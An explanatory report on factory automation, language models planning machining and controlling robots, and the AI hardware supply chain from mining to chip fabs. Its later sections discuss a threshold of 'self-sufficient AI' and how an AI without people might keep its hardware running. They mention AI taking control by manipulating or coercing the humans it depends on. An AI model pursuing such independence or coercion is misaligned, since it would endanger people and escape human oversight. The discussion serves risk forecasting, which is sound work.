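If a fully automated line costs $10 million, plus $2 million per product variant, and saves $2 a unit, it pays for itself after 6 million units with one variant. With ten variants, it must make 15 million units, or 1.5 million of each. If learned controllers cut the cost per variant to $500,000, the ten-variant line breaks even at 7.5 million units. Learned controllers could therefore make full automation worthwhile for products that now sell in numbers too small to justify it, provided they save more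 in engineering costs than they add in stoppage costs.

Siemens, which sells factory software, acknowledges that lights-out production is easiest with one standard product on a fixed schedule. But ChinaTechNews reports that Xiao Zhe, co-founder of the factory-software company Black Lake Technologies, told a Chinese industry conference that manufacturers now get smaller orders for more varieties. For factories with many variants, Siemens suggests a "lights-sparse" floor, where only some areas run without people.

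Most of the plants in the table also work this way, mainly because of cost. Assembly Magazine argues that a fully lights-out plant is often technically possible but hard to justify financially, especially in assembly. In the 1980s, IBM hoped to build printers with no people at all. Steve Ward, one of its managers, said in *Working Without Workers* that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money", and the company found better uses for it. This calculation assumes the company can hire that last person for an ordinary wage. An owner who couldn't count on human workers might pay far more to do without them.

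## AI models that plan production, program machines and run robots

Some of the workers still needed in a nearly unmanned factory never handle the product. They choose how to make each part, program the machines, schedule the jobs and work out why a line has stopped. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, could in principle do this work without a robot. During 2026, such models have also become much better at controlling robots.

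### How a drawing becomes a machined part

An engineering drawing gives a part's shape, its dimensions and its tolerances, which are the errors the designer can accept. A machine shop turns the drawing into metal in five steps:

1. A machinist plans the process, which means deciding which machine cuts which feature, in what order and from what piece of raw material (the stock).
2. The machinist chooses the workholding, the clamps that keep the stock still but leave the tool room to reach it.
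3. Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software turns each operation into a toolpath, the exact route of the cutting tool.
4. The CNC machine follows the toolpath.
5. Someone measures the part and corrects the program if a dimension is out of tolerance.

The machine receives the toolpath as short commands called G-code. On a lathe, which spins the part against a cutting tool, a typical line is "G1 X12 Z-30 F0.1". G1 means a straight cut, X12 means a diameter of 12 millimetres, Z-30 means a point 30 millimetres in from the end of the part, and F0.1 means the tool advances 0.1 millimetres per turn. At 2,000 turns a minute, a 30-millimetre cut takes nine seconds.

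CAM software calculates the coordinates, so a language model doesn't have to. The first two steps involve harder decisions, where a plan can look sensible but be impossible to carry out.

### A brass part in 2025

In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, Karvonen (2025) asked the leading models of the time to plan the machining of a thin brass part on a mill and a lathe. Karvonen, an AI researcher who has machined prototype rocket-engine parts, considered this a routine job. Most of the models couldn't describe the part correctly, missing flat areas cut into its round surface or inventing holes. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the features in about one attempt in four, but its plans still failed for physical reasons. It usually proposed clamping one end, cutting features elsewhere, and then turning the whole clamp to drill a hole in the section that the clamp covered.

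It also overlooked how easily the part would bend. A rod that sticks out of a clamp and feels a sideways force at its tip bends by

deflection = *FL*³ ÷ 3*EI*, with *I* = π*d*⁴ ÷ 64

where *F* is the force, *L* the length, *d* the diameter and *E* the stiffness of the material, about 100,000 newtons per square millimetre for brass. The finished part was 3/16 of an inch (4.8 millimetres) thick and more than ten times as long. At ten times as long, a cutting force of 20 newtons would bend it by about 0.3 millimetres, far more than most precision parts allow.

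Karvonen's solution was to start with a bar four times as thick and cut it to the final diameter in a single deep pass. As the tool moves from the free end towards the clamp, the metal between the tool and the clamp is still at full thickness. Because deflection depends on the fourth power of the diameter, this metal bends 256 times less than the finished part would. Gemini didn't suggest this technique, which machinists learn from mentors and which contradicts the usual advice to take several light cuts.

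Karvonen expected a period in which AI would automate much office work and leave many skilled physical jobs almost untouched.

### Lathe plans in 2026

Newer models do better. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy, a mechanical engineer who co-founded the firm Amodo, tested models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, on drawings of two parts to be made on a lathe. The models had to list every operation in a fixed format, and a program ran 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks on the order of the cuts, the tools and the dimensions.

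One trap was a bar long enough for the part but with only five millimetres to spare for clamping it and cutting it off. Every model avoided it every time. The models usually got the order of operations right and aimed for the middle of the tolerance range. But their plans sometimes left out supporting the free end of the bar, or resetting the position readout after trimming the end. Without that reset, every later dimension is off. Asking the models to review their own plans didn't raise the scores, even with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes.

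No model produced a fully working plan for the harder part. Andy explains that a plan generally has to pass every check, since most mistakes ruin the steps that follow. Small error rates therefore add up, as they do across stations on a production line. A model would have to pass each check 99.7% of the time to get 90% of its plans completely right, if each plan had 40 independent checks.

Both tests were harder than work in a real shop in one way, because the models couldn't cut a trial piece, measure it and change the plan, but easier in another, because a text plan omits much of the work. Both also predate GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September 2026, which is much better at spatial tasks. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a 3D model of a car's transmission, shown by OpenAI, that Astra had made in the design program FreeCAD. That is progress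 in design, but a convincing picture doesn't establish that the gears mesh or that a factory could cut them.

### PLC programs, schedules and faults

Programming a PLC should suit language models better than workholding does, because the program is text and an engineer can test it on a simulated machine. A model could easily write a rule that closes a clamp only when a part is present. But the rule can fail if the model works from a wrong description of the machine. If the description says the part sensor switches on when a part arrives, but an electrician has wired it to switch off, the clamp will close on an empty fixture and stay open on a full one. A simulation based on the same description won't show the error, so someone still has to check the program against the real wiring.

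Software already handles scheduling. Ten jobs can go through one machine in about 3.6 million sequences, and conventional optimisation programs search such possibilities well once they have the rules. A language model could help by turning a message such as "the plating firm collects on Thursday" into a rule that the optimiser can use.

Diagnosing faults requires more contact with the machine. If no signal shows that a clamp has closed, the cause may be low air pressure, a broken sensor or a metal chip under the jaw. A model can check the air pressure in the log, but it needs a camera, a robot or a person to find the chip.

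### From giving instructions to steering

Language models first worked with robots as planners. In 2022 Google's SayCan used one to split cleaning up a spill into steps, such as fetching a rag, and left the movements to other software. Companies still use general models this way. Epoch AI reports that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models, and that Musk has described Grok as the future coordinating layer for Optimus.

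*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested this planning role by itself. Models used simple driving commands to direct a robot vacuum through office chores related to delivering butter, so no arm or VLA could affect the result. The best model scored 40%, against an average of 95% for people, so planning was a separate weakness in late 2025.

Anthropic's Project Fetch tested whether a model could get an unfamiliar robot working. In August 2025 two teams of employees without robotics expertise, one with Claude's help and one without, tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Claude couldn't yet do the tasks alone. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. On the four that both human teams had completed, such as connecting to the dog's camera and laser scanner, it took under ten minutes on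 average. The team with Claude had needed three hours and the other team six.

This was mostly software work, and the robot dog's own controller handled the walking. Claude could steer the dog behind the ball but couldn't accurately knock the ball back to the starting point. The human teams hadn't managed to program that step either, though a more experienced roboticist did.

A month later, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the results depend on what the model controls. None of the models could write motor code that got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. When they chose each movement of a robot arm's gripper, they completed at most 5.5% of the tasks. The researchers paused the simulation while the models computed. Controlling a legged robot in real time would have required about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every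 2.5 to 5 seconds.

GPT-6 Astra was a clear advance in choosing gripper movements. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes trials in which Astra chose where the gripper should go, and a standard calculation called inverse kinematics found the joint angles to get it there. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. When someone let it directly control a robot dog's walking at 50 commands a second, it was too slow, and the run lasted five seconds.

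### The simulated humanoid

The most varied recent test is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Models used coding software to write and run programs that controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs, then ten scored runs in new rooms with different lighting, layouts and task details. It could carry over only its notes and code from the practice runs.

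GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored runs. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, in 41. Astra succeeded in all 40 of its runs on four tasks, which were playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, and walking to a goal. The other models also reached the goal in every navigation run. Astra succeeded in only 21 of 60 runs on the other six tasks, which were making a chess move, putting a box on a shelf, loading a dishwasher, loading a washing machine, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants.

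Together, the models put five dishes into the rack in 90 runs, and no laundry into the washing machine. They have as much trouble with cloth as VLAs do. The perfect score on the conveyor task is more relevant to factories, but it depends on how realistically the simulator models contact between the parts.

### Real robots

Insertion is much harder for a general model on real hardware. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, an October 2026 study, tested the original GPT-6 Astra on eight real robots without demonstrations or robot-specific training. The model picked and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts, but it failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Eleven failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24%. With one wheeled robot, the model navigated to an object in 9 of 23 attempts.

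GPT-6.2 Astra does considerably better than GPT-6 Astra on Ember-0, a test run by the robotics company XDOF in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), its average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. With 480 attempts, luck can't explain a difference of that size. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

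The table shows how much of the movement each model controlled.

| Robot | What the model set | What other software did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum (Sharrock and colleagues) | Driving commands | Ran the wheels | 40%; people 95% |
| Robot dog (Ilie and colleagues) | A program that steers the dog | Walking and balance | Quick set-up; ball not fetched |
| Simulated humanoid (Berman and colleagues) | Code for the motors | None | Never stood up |
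| Robot arm (机器之心) | Gripper positions | Joint angles | Block 19 of 20; puzzle piece 2 of 20 |
| Real G1 humanoid (*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*) | Arm joints, hand open or closed, walking speed | Balance and gait | Picking up 2 of 3; walking 3 of 3 |

AI models don't always control robots better when other software supplies ready-made motions. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time in an object-selection test when it steered a two-armed robot from camera images. When it had to choose from a list of ready-made motions, it succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier test. But it was then working from text descriptions, so the lack of images may have lowered its score more than the list of motions did.

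The general model can hand some of the movement to a VLA and supervise it. Berman and colleagues found that every model they tested made a VLA worse on tasks it had trained for, because the models overrode good movements. In the October study, supervision helped on a harder simulated benchmark. The VLA succeeded 7% of the time alone, GPT-6 Astra 16%, and the two together 26% when Astra reviewed four proposed movements at a time. Supervision may help mainly when the VLA is weak, which would explain both results. Berman and colleagues also saw a small benefit from some models on three unfamiliar tasks that their VLA always failed.

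### Reading gauges and checking the work

A model that runs machinery also has to read instruments, one of the jobs Google DeepMind intends for its ER planner models. To read a dial, a model has to find the needle, its pivot and the marks on the scale, then convert the needle's angle into a value. On a pressure gauge that runs from 0 to 10 bar over 270 degrees, a needle at 108 degrees shows 4 bar, and a five-degree error changes the reading by almost 0.2 bar. Modern machines report such values digitally, so this skill matters most with older equipment.

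Judging whether a physical job is finished is harder. The October study describes GPT-6 Astra trying to hang a mug on a peg. The model judged that the mug was hanging because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the peg had never gone through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. In a jigsaw task, the model detected that something was still wrong but could not identify which gap to close, and its corrections pulled the pieces apart. A model used to find faults on a production line would face the same problem.

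AI models control robots better when they have better views and simple measuring tools. With a one-armed robot, the model couldn't see the mouth of a vase below the flower it was holding, and dropped the flower beside it. With a two-armed robot, it moved the free arm to point its wrist camera at the vase, then put the flower in. Berman and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that it could place on an image to find out what was there and how far away it was. The model's success rate on ten robot-arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A factory could supply such measurements more easily than a home could, because it can install fixed cameras and sensors around the work.

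### Speed and cost

Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, now ranks two general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, above every specialised robot controller. Its paper *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares models by the odds that one outscores another on the same benchmark. For two years, the leading model's odds against π0, Physical Intelligence's 2024 model, doubled about every five months. Since September, they have doubled about every five weeks. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, because GPT-6.2 Astra does far better than its coding ability would predict, but public results are not enough to tell whether they have.

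A model can beat an older one more often and still not be useful for work. The leading general model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a benchmark with real robots. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computation. A worker paid $20 an hour would cost $10 for that half hour and would probably finish much sooner. If models kept improving at the pace since September for another year, the leading model would finish nine in ten of these tasks, at about three minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace measured over two years, it would finish about a quarter.

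Williams quotes researchers who disagree about whether one large model could both reason and move a robot well. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks it could. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts it because Astra is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Astra is also too large to run on the robot, which would need a small local model whenever the connection failed.

A factory can use both kinds of model, because a general model can do engineering work instead of operating the robot. It can write a program once, which an ordinary controller can then run thousands of times at almost no cost. It can also build simulations or help produce training data for a faster VLA. Project Fetch is better evidence for this use than for direct control, since Claude did best at connecting sensors and writing code. Such work is part of a system integrator's job, and the shortage of integrators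 also limits the use of ordinary robots.

### From an order to a finished part

To fill an order on its own, an AI would have to connect production planning to the machines. An unattended machining cell can already load stock, cut it and measure the result once it has a program and fixtures. The AI would have to supply both for each new part, then deal with any problems with the first piece. Andy warns against assuming that this takes only a program reader and a large store of tools and stock, and expects many unforeseen problems in connecting the system's components.

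People also helped in the robot tests. In Project Fetch, a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved each command and let Claude move on to the next task. In the October study, people wrote down the robots' joint limits and camera positions for the model, and on some robots they also suggested where to grip. An operator held an emergency stop, and a person judged the outcome. XDOF's staff labelled failed grasps and collisions. Companies may stop using people to approve commands and label results once they trust the models, but a person or another system still has to reset the workspace and step in before a bad movement breaks the machine.

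### What machinists know that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but can't easily put into words, or have never had a reason to write down. Fortune (2026) calls the machine operator the real bottleneck in manufacturing, because an operator's experience is hard to pass on.

Some of this knowledge is easy to transfer once somebody notices that it's missing. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it steadily with both hands after a hint to hold the handles. Karvonen's deep cut can also be explained in a few sentences. How a cut should sound, or how hard to tighten a clamp on a thin tube, would take more explanation.

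Factory records could supply some of the remaining training data. Andy suspects that machine shops have valuable data on old hard drives: drawings, inspection results and the G-code that produced the parts. These files link a problem to a solution and a measured outcome. But they rarely show why the machinist chose a particular clamp, and a shop that keeps only the final program loses the record of its failed attempts.

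Cameras can capture some of what the files omit. 机器之心 reports that Wenli Xiao, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon, recorded a person doing a new task and gave Astra the video, and Astra did the task with a robot arm on the first try. One success is weak evidence, but larger sets of demonstrations have also worked better than experts expected. Holson told Scientific American that he had thought a robot would need force sensing to insert a key, until he learned that Physical Intelligence's robots did it by vision alone. It is less clear whether the same approach can teach a robot to detect a vibrating tool or an overtightened clamp, because the problem may not be visible until the part is ruined.

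Karvonen doubted that models could learn physical work by trial and error, as they learn coding, because feedback is slow and mistakes are expensive. Badly applied waterproofing, for example, may take years to cause rot. Machining is better suited to trial and error, since a measuring machine can check a part's dimensions minutes after the cut, and CAM software can simulate most operations beforehand. But a wrong movement can drive the tool into the clamp, and Karvonen said a single mistake with heavy machinery can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

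Current models learn from practice, within limits. In the October study, GPT-6 Astra prepared notes and code from recorded demonstrations, and its success rate on four simulated humanoid tasks rose from 71% to 91%. The notes helped less as the new tasks became less like the recorded ones. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports that the leading models of March 2026 failed at difficult building tasks, and suggests that the main reason was poor exploration, both of physical actions and of ideas. A machinist who has never made a thin brass part will cut a few test pieces, change one thing at a time and keep what works. A model could do the same with cheap stock and a measuring machine, provided that limits on speed and force kept a bad test cut from wrecking the machine tool.

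## The supply chain behind AI hardware, stage by stage

A machine shop that planned and cut its own parts would still rely on people elsewhere for its steel, cutting tools, electricity and the chips in its controllers. An AI trying to manage without people would have the same problem, with many more suppliers. Which suppliers matter depends on what the AI has to do. To keep existing data centres running, it needs electricity, cooling and repairs. To replace hardware as it wears out, it also needs working chip factories and their suppliers. To expand, it also needs new mines, factories and power plants.

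### How long the hardware lasts

Electricity is the most urgent need. If the grid fails, batteries power a data centre for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators usually run out of fuel within a few days. An AI without people would therefore have to keep power plants and the grid working from the start.

The computers can go much longer without maintenance. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. Nobody could repair anything inside, yet the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land.

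AI chips run hotter and work harder than those servers did. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, 148 processor faults and 72 memory faults interrupted the work in 54 days. As a yearly rate, that is

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%.

If each fault disabled a chip for good and nobody replaced it, about 62% of the chips would still work after five years. That figure is too low for the chips themselves, because many faults clear after a restart. But it leaves out failures of pumps and power supplies, and one such failure can stop a whole rack.

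In their 2025 accounts, Amazon spread the cost of some servers over five years, Meta over five and a half, and Microsoft and Alphabet over six. These lifetimes partly reflect how quickly better chips appear, so an AI that couldn't get new ones might run the old ones for longer. The number it would have to replace is

chips per year = chips in use ÷ lifetime in years.

Maintaining a stock of 6 million chips that last six years takes 1 million replacements a year. If the stock doubled over the past year, the factories must have made about 3 million chips, three times as many. Replacement therefore takes much less capacity than growth, but nearly all the same skills. A fab (a chip factory) running at a third of its normal output still needs every type of gas, spare part and repair.

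Chipmaking machines last longer than the chips they make. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. About 95% of the systems it sold in the last 30 years are still in use, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. An AI that took over today's fabs might need few new lithography machines for years, as long as it had parts for the old ones. But it would have to start making replacement chips well before it ran short, because turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

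The AI could begin expanding without new hardware by compressing itself into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, it would have to build more hardware. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) notes that complex factories often take more than a year to build, so even a well-run physical expansion would start slowly.

### Self-sufficient AI as a threshold

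In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, proposes a threshold that covers this whole supply chain. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, the AIs and their chips, robots and industry could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely".

To meet this definition, AI needs enough robots in place to do the work, as well as the ability to do it. If AI could run power plants but had too few robots to replace the people running them, losing those people would make the grid fail before the AI could build more. Cotra counts this dependence on deployment as an advantage, and expects companies to automate the whole chain quickly once they can. The threshold is also directly linked to extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy itself too. But an AI might take control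 earlier by manipulating or coercing the people it still needed.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years of January 2026 and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks robot controllers are the main limit and will improve quickly, while Lee stresses durability, repair costs and the last few per cent of tasks.

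In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra splits the threshold into three. At adequacy, an industry would still produce something if all its people were removed. At parity, removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people. Beyond supremacy, removing the people would increase output. Cotra argues that no major industry has reached even adequacy. A combine harvester, for example, does the work of many farmhands but still needs people to run it.

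This is a better test than the percentage of tasks that machines do, because even a highly automated mine soon stops without people if it needs them to unblock its crusher.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that if people must still do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This requires people to cooperate, so a single essential task that no machine can do would still stop the supply chain for an AI without people.

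A less demanding measure is the number of people an AI would need. Cotra guesses that tens of millions now sustain the world's AI systems, and would most like to see that number tracked over time. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a small group of willing or coerced helpers. Lee doubts it will fall that far, because the jobs are in many different places. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, somebody has to be there. Somebody else has to climb a telephone pole to replace a fibre-optic cable.

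These helpers might not need to be skilled. Lee accepts that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. Forethought also expects a period of AI-directed human labour before fully automated factories. Dependence on people would then decline gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which considers machine industry in space, likewise calls this dependence "neither binary nor permanent".

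### Mining and refining

Globaia's *AI Chain* maps about 400 sites that AI hardware depends on. They include sources of iron ore (Carajás, Brazil), very pure quartz (Spruce Pine, North Carolina), rare earths (Bayan Obo, China) and cobalt (Kolwezi, Democratic Republic of the Congo).

Surface mines have some of the most mature autonomous heavy machinery. A driverless haul truck follows a digital map using satellite positioning, while radar and laser scanners detect obstacles and a central system assigns its destination. Rio Tinto reported in 2017 that each of its driverless trucks in Western Australia worked about 700 hours a year more than a truck with a driver, at about 15% lower cost. The extra hours, equal to 8% of a year, come largely from not stopping for breaks and shift changes.

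Mines suit driverless trucks because the owner controls the roads and can keep other traffic out. But people still load explosives into blast holes, change tyres taller than themselves, and operate most of the excavators that fill the trucks. Refining needs fewer people on the floor. At the Ansteel plant, for example, staff run the ore mills from two kilometres away. The hardest jobs for a robot are probably unplanned repairs, such as freeing a boulder from a crusher or replacing a torn conveyor belt. Each breakdown leaves heavy parts in a different position, often under tension and covered in dust.

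Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow an automated economy. That is a good answer to worries about expensive ore, but not to worries about a halt in supply, because a fab can't make up for missing quartz with more of another input.

### Materials and chemicals

Fabs buy extremely pure silicon wafers, gases, acids and light-sensitive coatings. Making these materials involves much less handling than assembling a machine. Pumps move liquids and gases through pipes, and valves control the flow, so no person or robot has to pick them up.

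Conventional controllers already keep most temperatures and pressures steady. In 2022, an AI system from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Conventional controllers couldn't control this process, so operators had previously adjusted the valves themselves.

People still collect some samples, change filters, connect gas cylinders and replace leaking pump seals. Every few years a plant shuts down so that contractors can open its tanks and pipes, clean them and replace worn parts. Much of that work is in cramped spaces that may contain poisonous residues. The danger to people is a reason to use robots, but a robot would have to loosen corroded bolts and then reseal the joints without leaks.

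### Chip fabs

A fab builds a chip in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, coat it with light-sensitive material, print a pattern, develop it and etch away what isn't needed. They may then fire ions into the silicon to change its electrical properties, before removing the coating and starting the next layer. The process takes hundreds of steps.

People rarely touch the wafers. An overhead track delivers them to each machine in sealed boxes, usually 25 to a box. The machine opens the box, loads the settings for that step, processes the wafers and returns them. Measuring machines check the results, and software adjusts the next exposure.

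Almost everything around this flow still involves people. *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (이호길, 2026) lists equipment maintenance, parts supply and building upkeep as jobs that still need staff at Samsung's fabs.

Maintenance shows why. In an etching machine, reactive gas removes material from the wafer but also leaves deposits on the chamber walls. If the deposits flake off, they ruin chips. So after a set number of wafers, a technician has to:

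1. stop the machine and flush out the toxic gas
2. open the chamber and remove worn parts, some of them brittle
3. clean the inside without leaving dust or fibres
4. fit new parts, tighten the bolts evenly and close the lid
5. pump out the air, check for leaks and run test wafers

A robot would need strength for the lid, a light touch for the brittle parts and a way to tell whether a seal is seated properly. Learned controllers are weakest at these contact tasks.

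Shim's *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* summarises an April 2026 paper on such maintenance from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. More than 97% of component logistics, including packaging and delivery, isn't designed for robots. After the industry recognises that a standard matters for autonomous fabs, fabs take more than eight years on average to put it into use. SEMI wants robot-ready equipment, modular designs, and common packaging and data formats.

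SEMI says the remaining problem is interoperability, not technology, but it develops standards, so it has a reason to see the problem that way. Better handles and connectors would certainly help, just as simpler parts made older factories easier to automate. But the technology is also still a problem when a robot can screw in a light bulb only 36% of the time.

### Getting a process back to normal

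A repaired machine may not behave exactly as it did before, so engineers run test wafers, measure them and adjust the settings until the results match. Small errors matter because there are so many steps. If each of 500 steps ruined one chip in a thousand, only 61% of the chips would survive, compared with 95% if each step ruined one in ten thousand.

Some chip defects also show up only in the electrical tests at the end of the line, which can be weeks or months after the fault occurred. ASML sells an inspection machine with 25 electron beams that can reveal problems up to six weeks earlier, but someone still has to work out which machine caused the defect and why.

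Lee uses this kind of work to argue that self-sufficient AI is far off. If every employee in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on such knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable AI will be able to learn the rest by trial and error.

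Cotra's first reply is stronger for fabs than for a small machine shop, because fabs already record enormous amounts of data. Her second reply is harder to rely on, because if each result takes months, even a very capable AI can't run many experiments in sequence, although it can run many in parallel.

### What chipmakers plan

In March 2026, Samsung presented a plan for an autonomous fab. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) describes a Samsung video in which a mobile robot brings parts to a faulty machine and a humanoid inspects the machine. The video illustrated the plan and did not show robots at work in a fab. Samsung also said that software agents that diagnose faults and start a response had cut recovery time to about a third of its previous length.

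By September Samsung had set up a robotics organisation for its fabs. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* that preventive maintenance would probably be the organisation's first target. According to 이호길, Samsung plans to choose partner companies by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots to work from 2028.

SK Hynix, which makes memory chips for AI processors, wants an autonomous chip factory by 2030. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026) reports that the company's software has already cut the time spent on tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than half. The company also plans to use mobile and camera-equipped robots, and expects to hold about 30% fewer spare parts as a result. According to TrendForce, it is testing AI agents in production equipment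 and has reportedly tied some employees' performance targets to deploying the software.

Robots from different makers will also have to work in the same building. *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the three rivals are developing a common charging standard for mobile robots in fabs. The effort is still at an early stage, since the companies have yet to agree on chargers.

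The software results are promising, but they cover diagnosis better than repair. If finding a fault takes two hours and fixing it takes two more, halving the search time saves a quarter of the total, and a technician still has to come and make the repair. The schedules also look ambitious given SEMI's eight-year gap, which would put routine use in about 2034 if counted from 2026.

Lee asks why a fab would replace its remaining people, since the savings on wages would be modest and the machines might run no faster. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more fabs. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI processors, can't expand fast enough to meet demand, and new fabs elsewhere struggle to find trained staff. That seems a good reason to automate maintenance, even if each robot costs more than a technician.

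### Lithography machines and their suppliers

The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and ASML is the only company that makes the machines. They need little human help in normal operation. One recent model prints 220 wafers an hour.

Maintaining ASML's machines takes a lot of labour. ASML's *Customer support* puts the support staff at around 10,000. A recruitment page, also titled *Customer Support*, lists over 9,500 engineers for more than 5,000 machines, or almost two per machine. If they all worked in five crews to cover the whole week, one engineer would be on duty for every two or three machines. Fabs also have their own technicians.

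ASML's *Field service engineer* lists the tasks at customers' sites as installation, repair, retrofits, upgrades and preventive maintenance. Installation is the largest task. ASML's newest type of EUV machine ships in about 250 crates, and about 250 engineers need about six months to assemble it. They have to join and align large modules inside a cleanroom, where a trace of dirt on a mirror can spoil the image, and no robot has shown that it can do anything close to this work.

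Lithography machines also need spare parts. ASML keeps stocks near its customers and meets more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours, but those stocks would run down without new deliveries. Its machines also depend on about 5,100 suppliers, including Carl Zeiss, which makes the optics, and on mines for the rare earths used in their magnets.

It is hard to say how well old machines would survive without ASML. The 95% figure describes machines that their manufacturer still supports, and most are simpler than EUV machines, which ASML has shipped for mass production only since 2018. To keep the PAS 5500, a model from the early 1990s, going until at least 2035, ASML is redesigning electronics that nobody makes any more. It is also recovering lost documentation and reverse-engineering its own equipment, partly because experienced engineers are retiring. This supports Lee's point that knowledge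 disappears with people, but it also shows that engineers can rebuild some of it from the machine.

### Packaging and server assembly

Packaging turns a finished wafer into parts that fit into a server. Machines cut the wafer into chips, place each processor beside stacks of memory, and connect them through thousands of tiny solder joints. The chips are rigid and arrive in known positions, so machines do nearly all the placing.

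Printing the connections is getting faster too. ASML shipped its first lithography machine for advanced packaging in 2025, with up to four times the productivity of existing equipment. That figure measures output per machine, and people still replenish materials, change tooling and investigate defects. The hardest problem is often a package that bends as it heats and cools, because bending can crack the joints and the cause may lie in the materials, the design or an earlier step.

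Server assembly involves more ordinary manual work. Machines place components on circuit boards, then people fit the boards, cooling plates, hoses and cables into racks. One of Nvidia's Blackwell racks contains more than 5,000 copper cables. According to *Samsung to use humanoid robots and agentic AI* (Folowosele, 2026), Foxconn, which makes many AI servers, announced in October 2025 that it would start using two-legged robots to assemble them within six months. The start date doesn't show how many servers the robots build or how often they need help.

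Making servers easier to assemble may do more for automation than giving robots better hands. In January 2026 Nvidia said that the computing trays for its next generation, Rubin, contain no cables and take as little as one-eighteenth of the time to assemble. Designing for easy assembly also let robots build IBM's Proprinter. The new trays still have hoses and connections between them, and someone still has to find the loose connector when a rack fails its test. People do this by unplugging and reseating parts one at a time.

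### Building data centres

Earthmoving is the part of construction closest to autonomy. On a commercial job in Utah, a wheel loader automated by the company Actor loads material into a dump truck using models from Physical Intelligence. Nobody sits in the loader, though someone may supervise it remotely. Neither company has published how many loads it moves per hour or how often people intervene. Physical Intelligence also says some customers had trouble with network connections, which is a serious problem for such a heavy machine.

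The result shows that methods developed for folding laundry can also control heavy machinery. But loading gravel leaves room for error. The loader can scoop again if the bucket comes up half full, and it doesn't matter where each stone lands.

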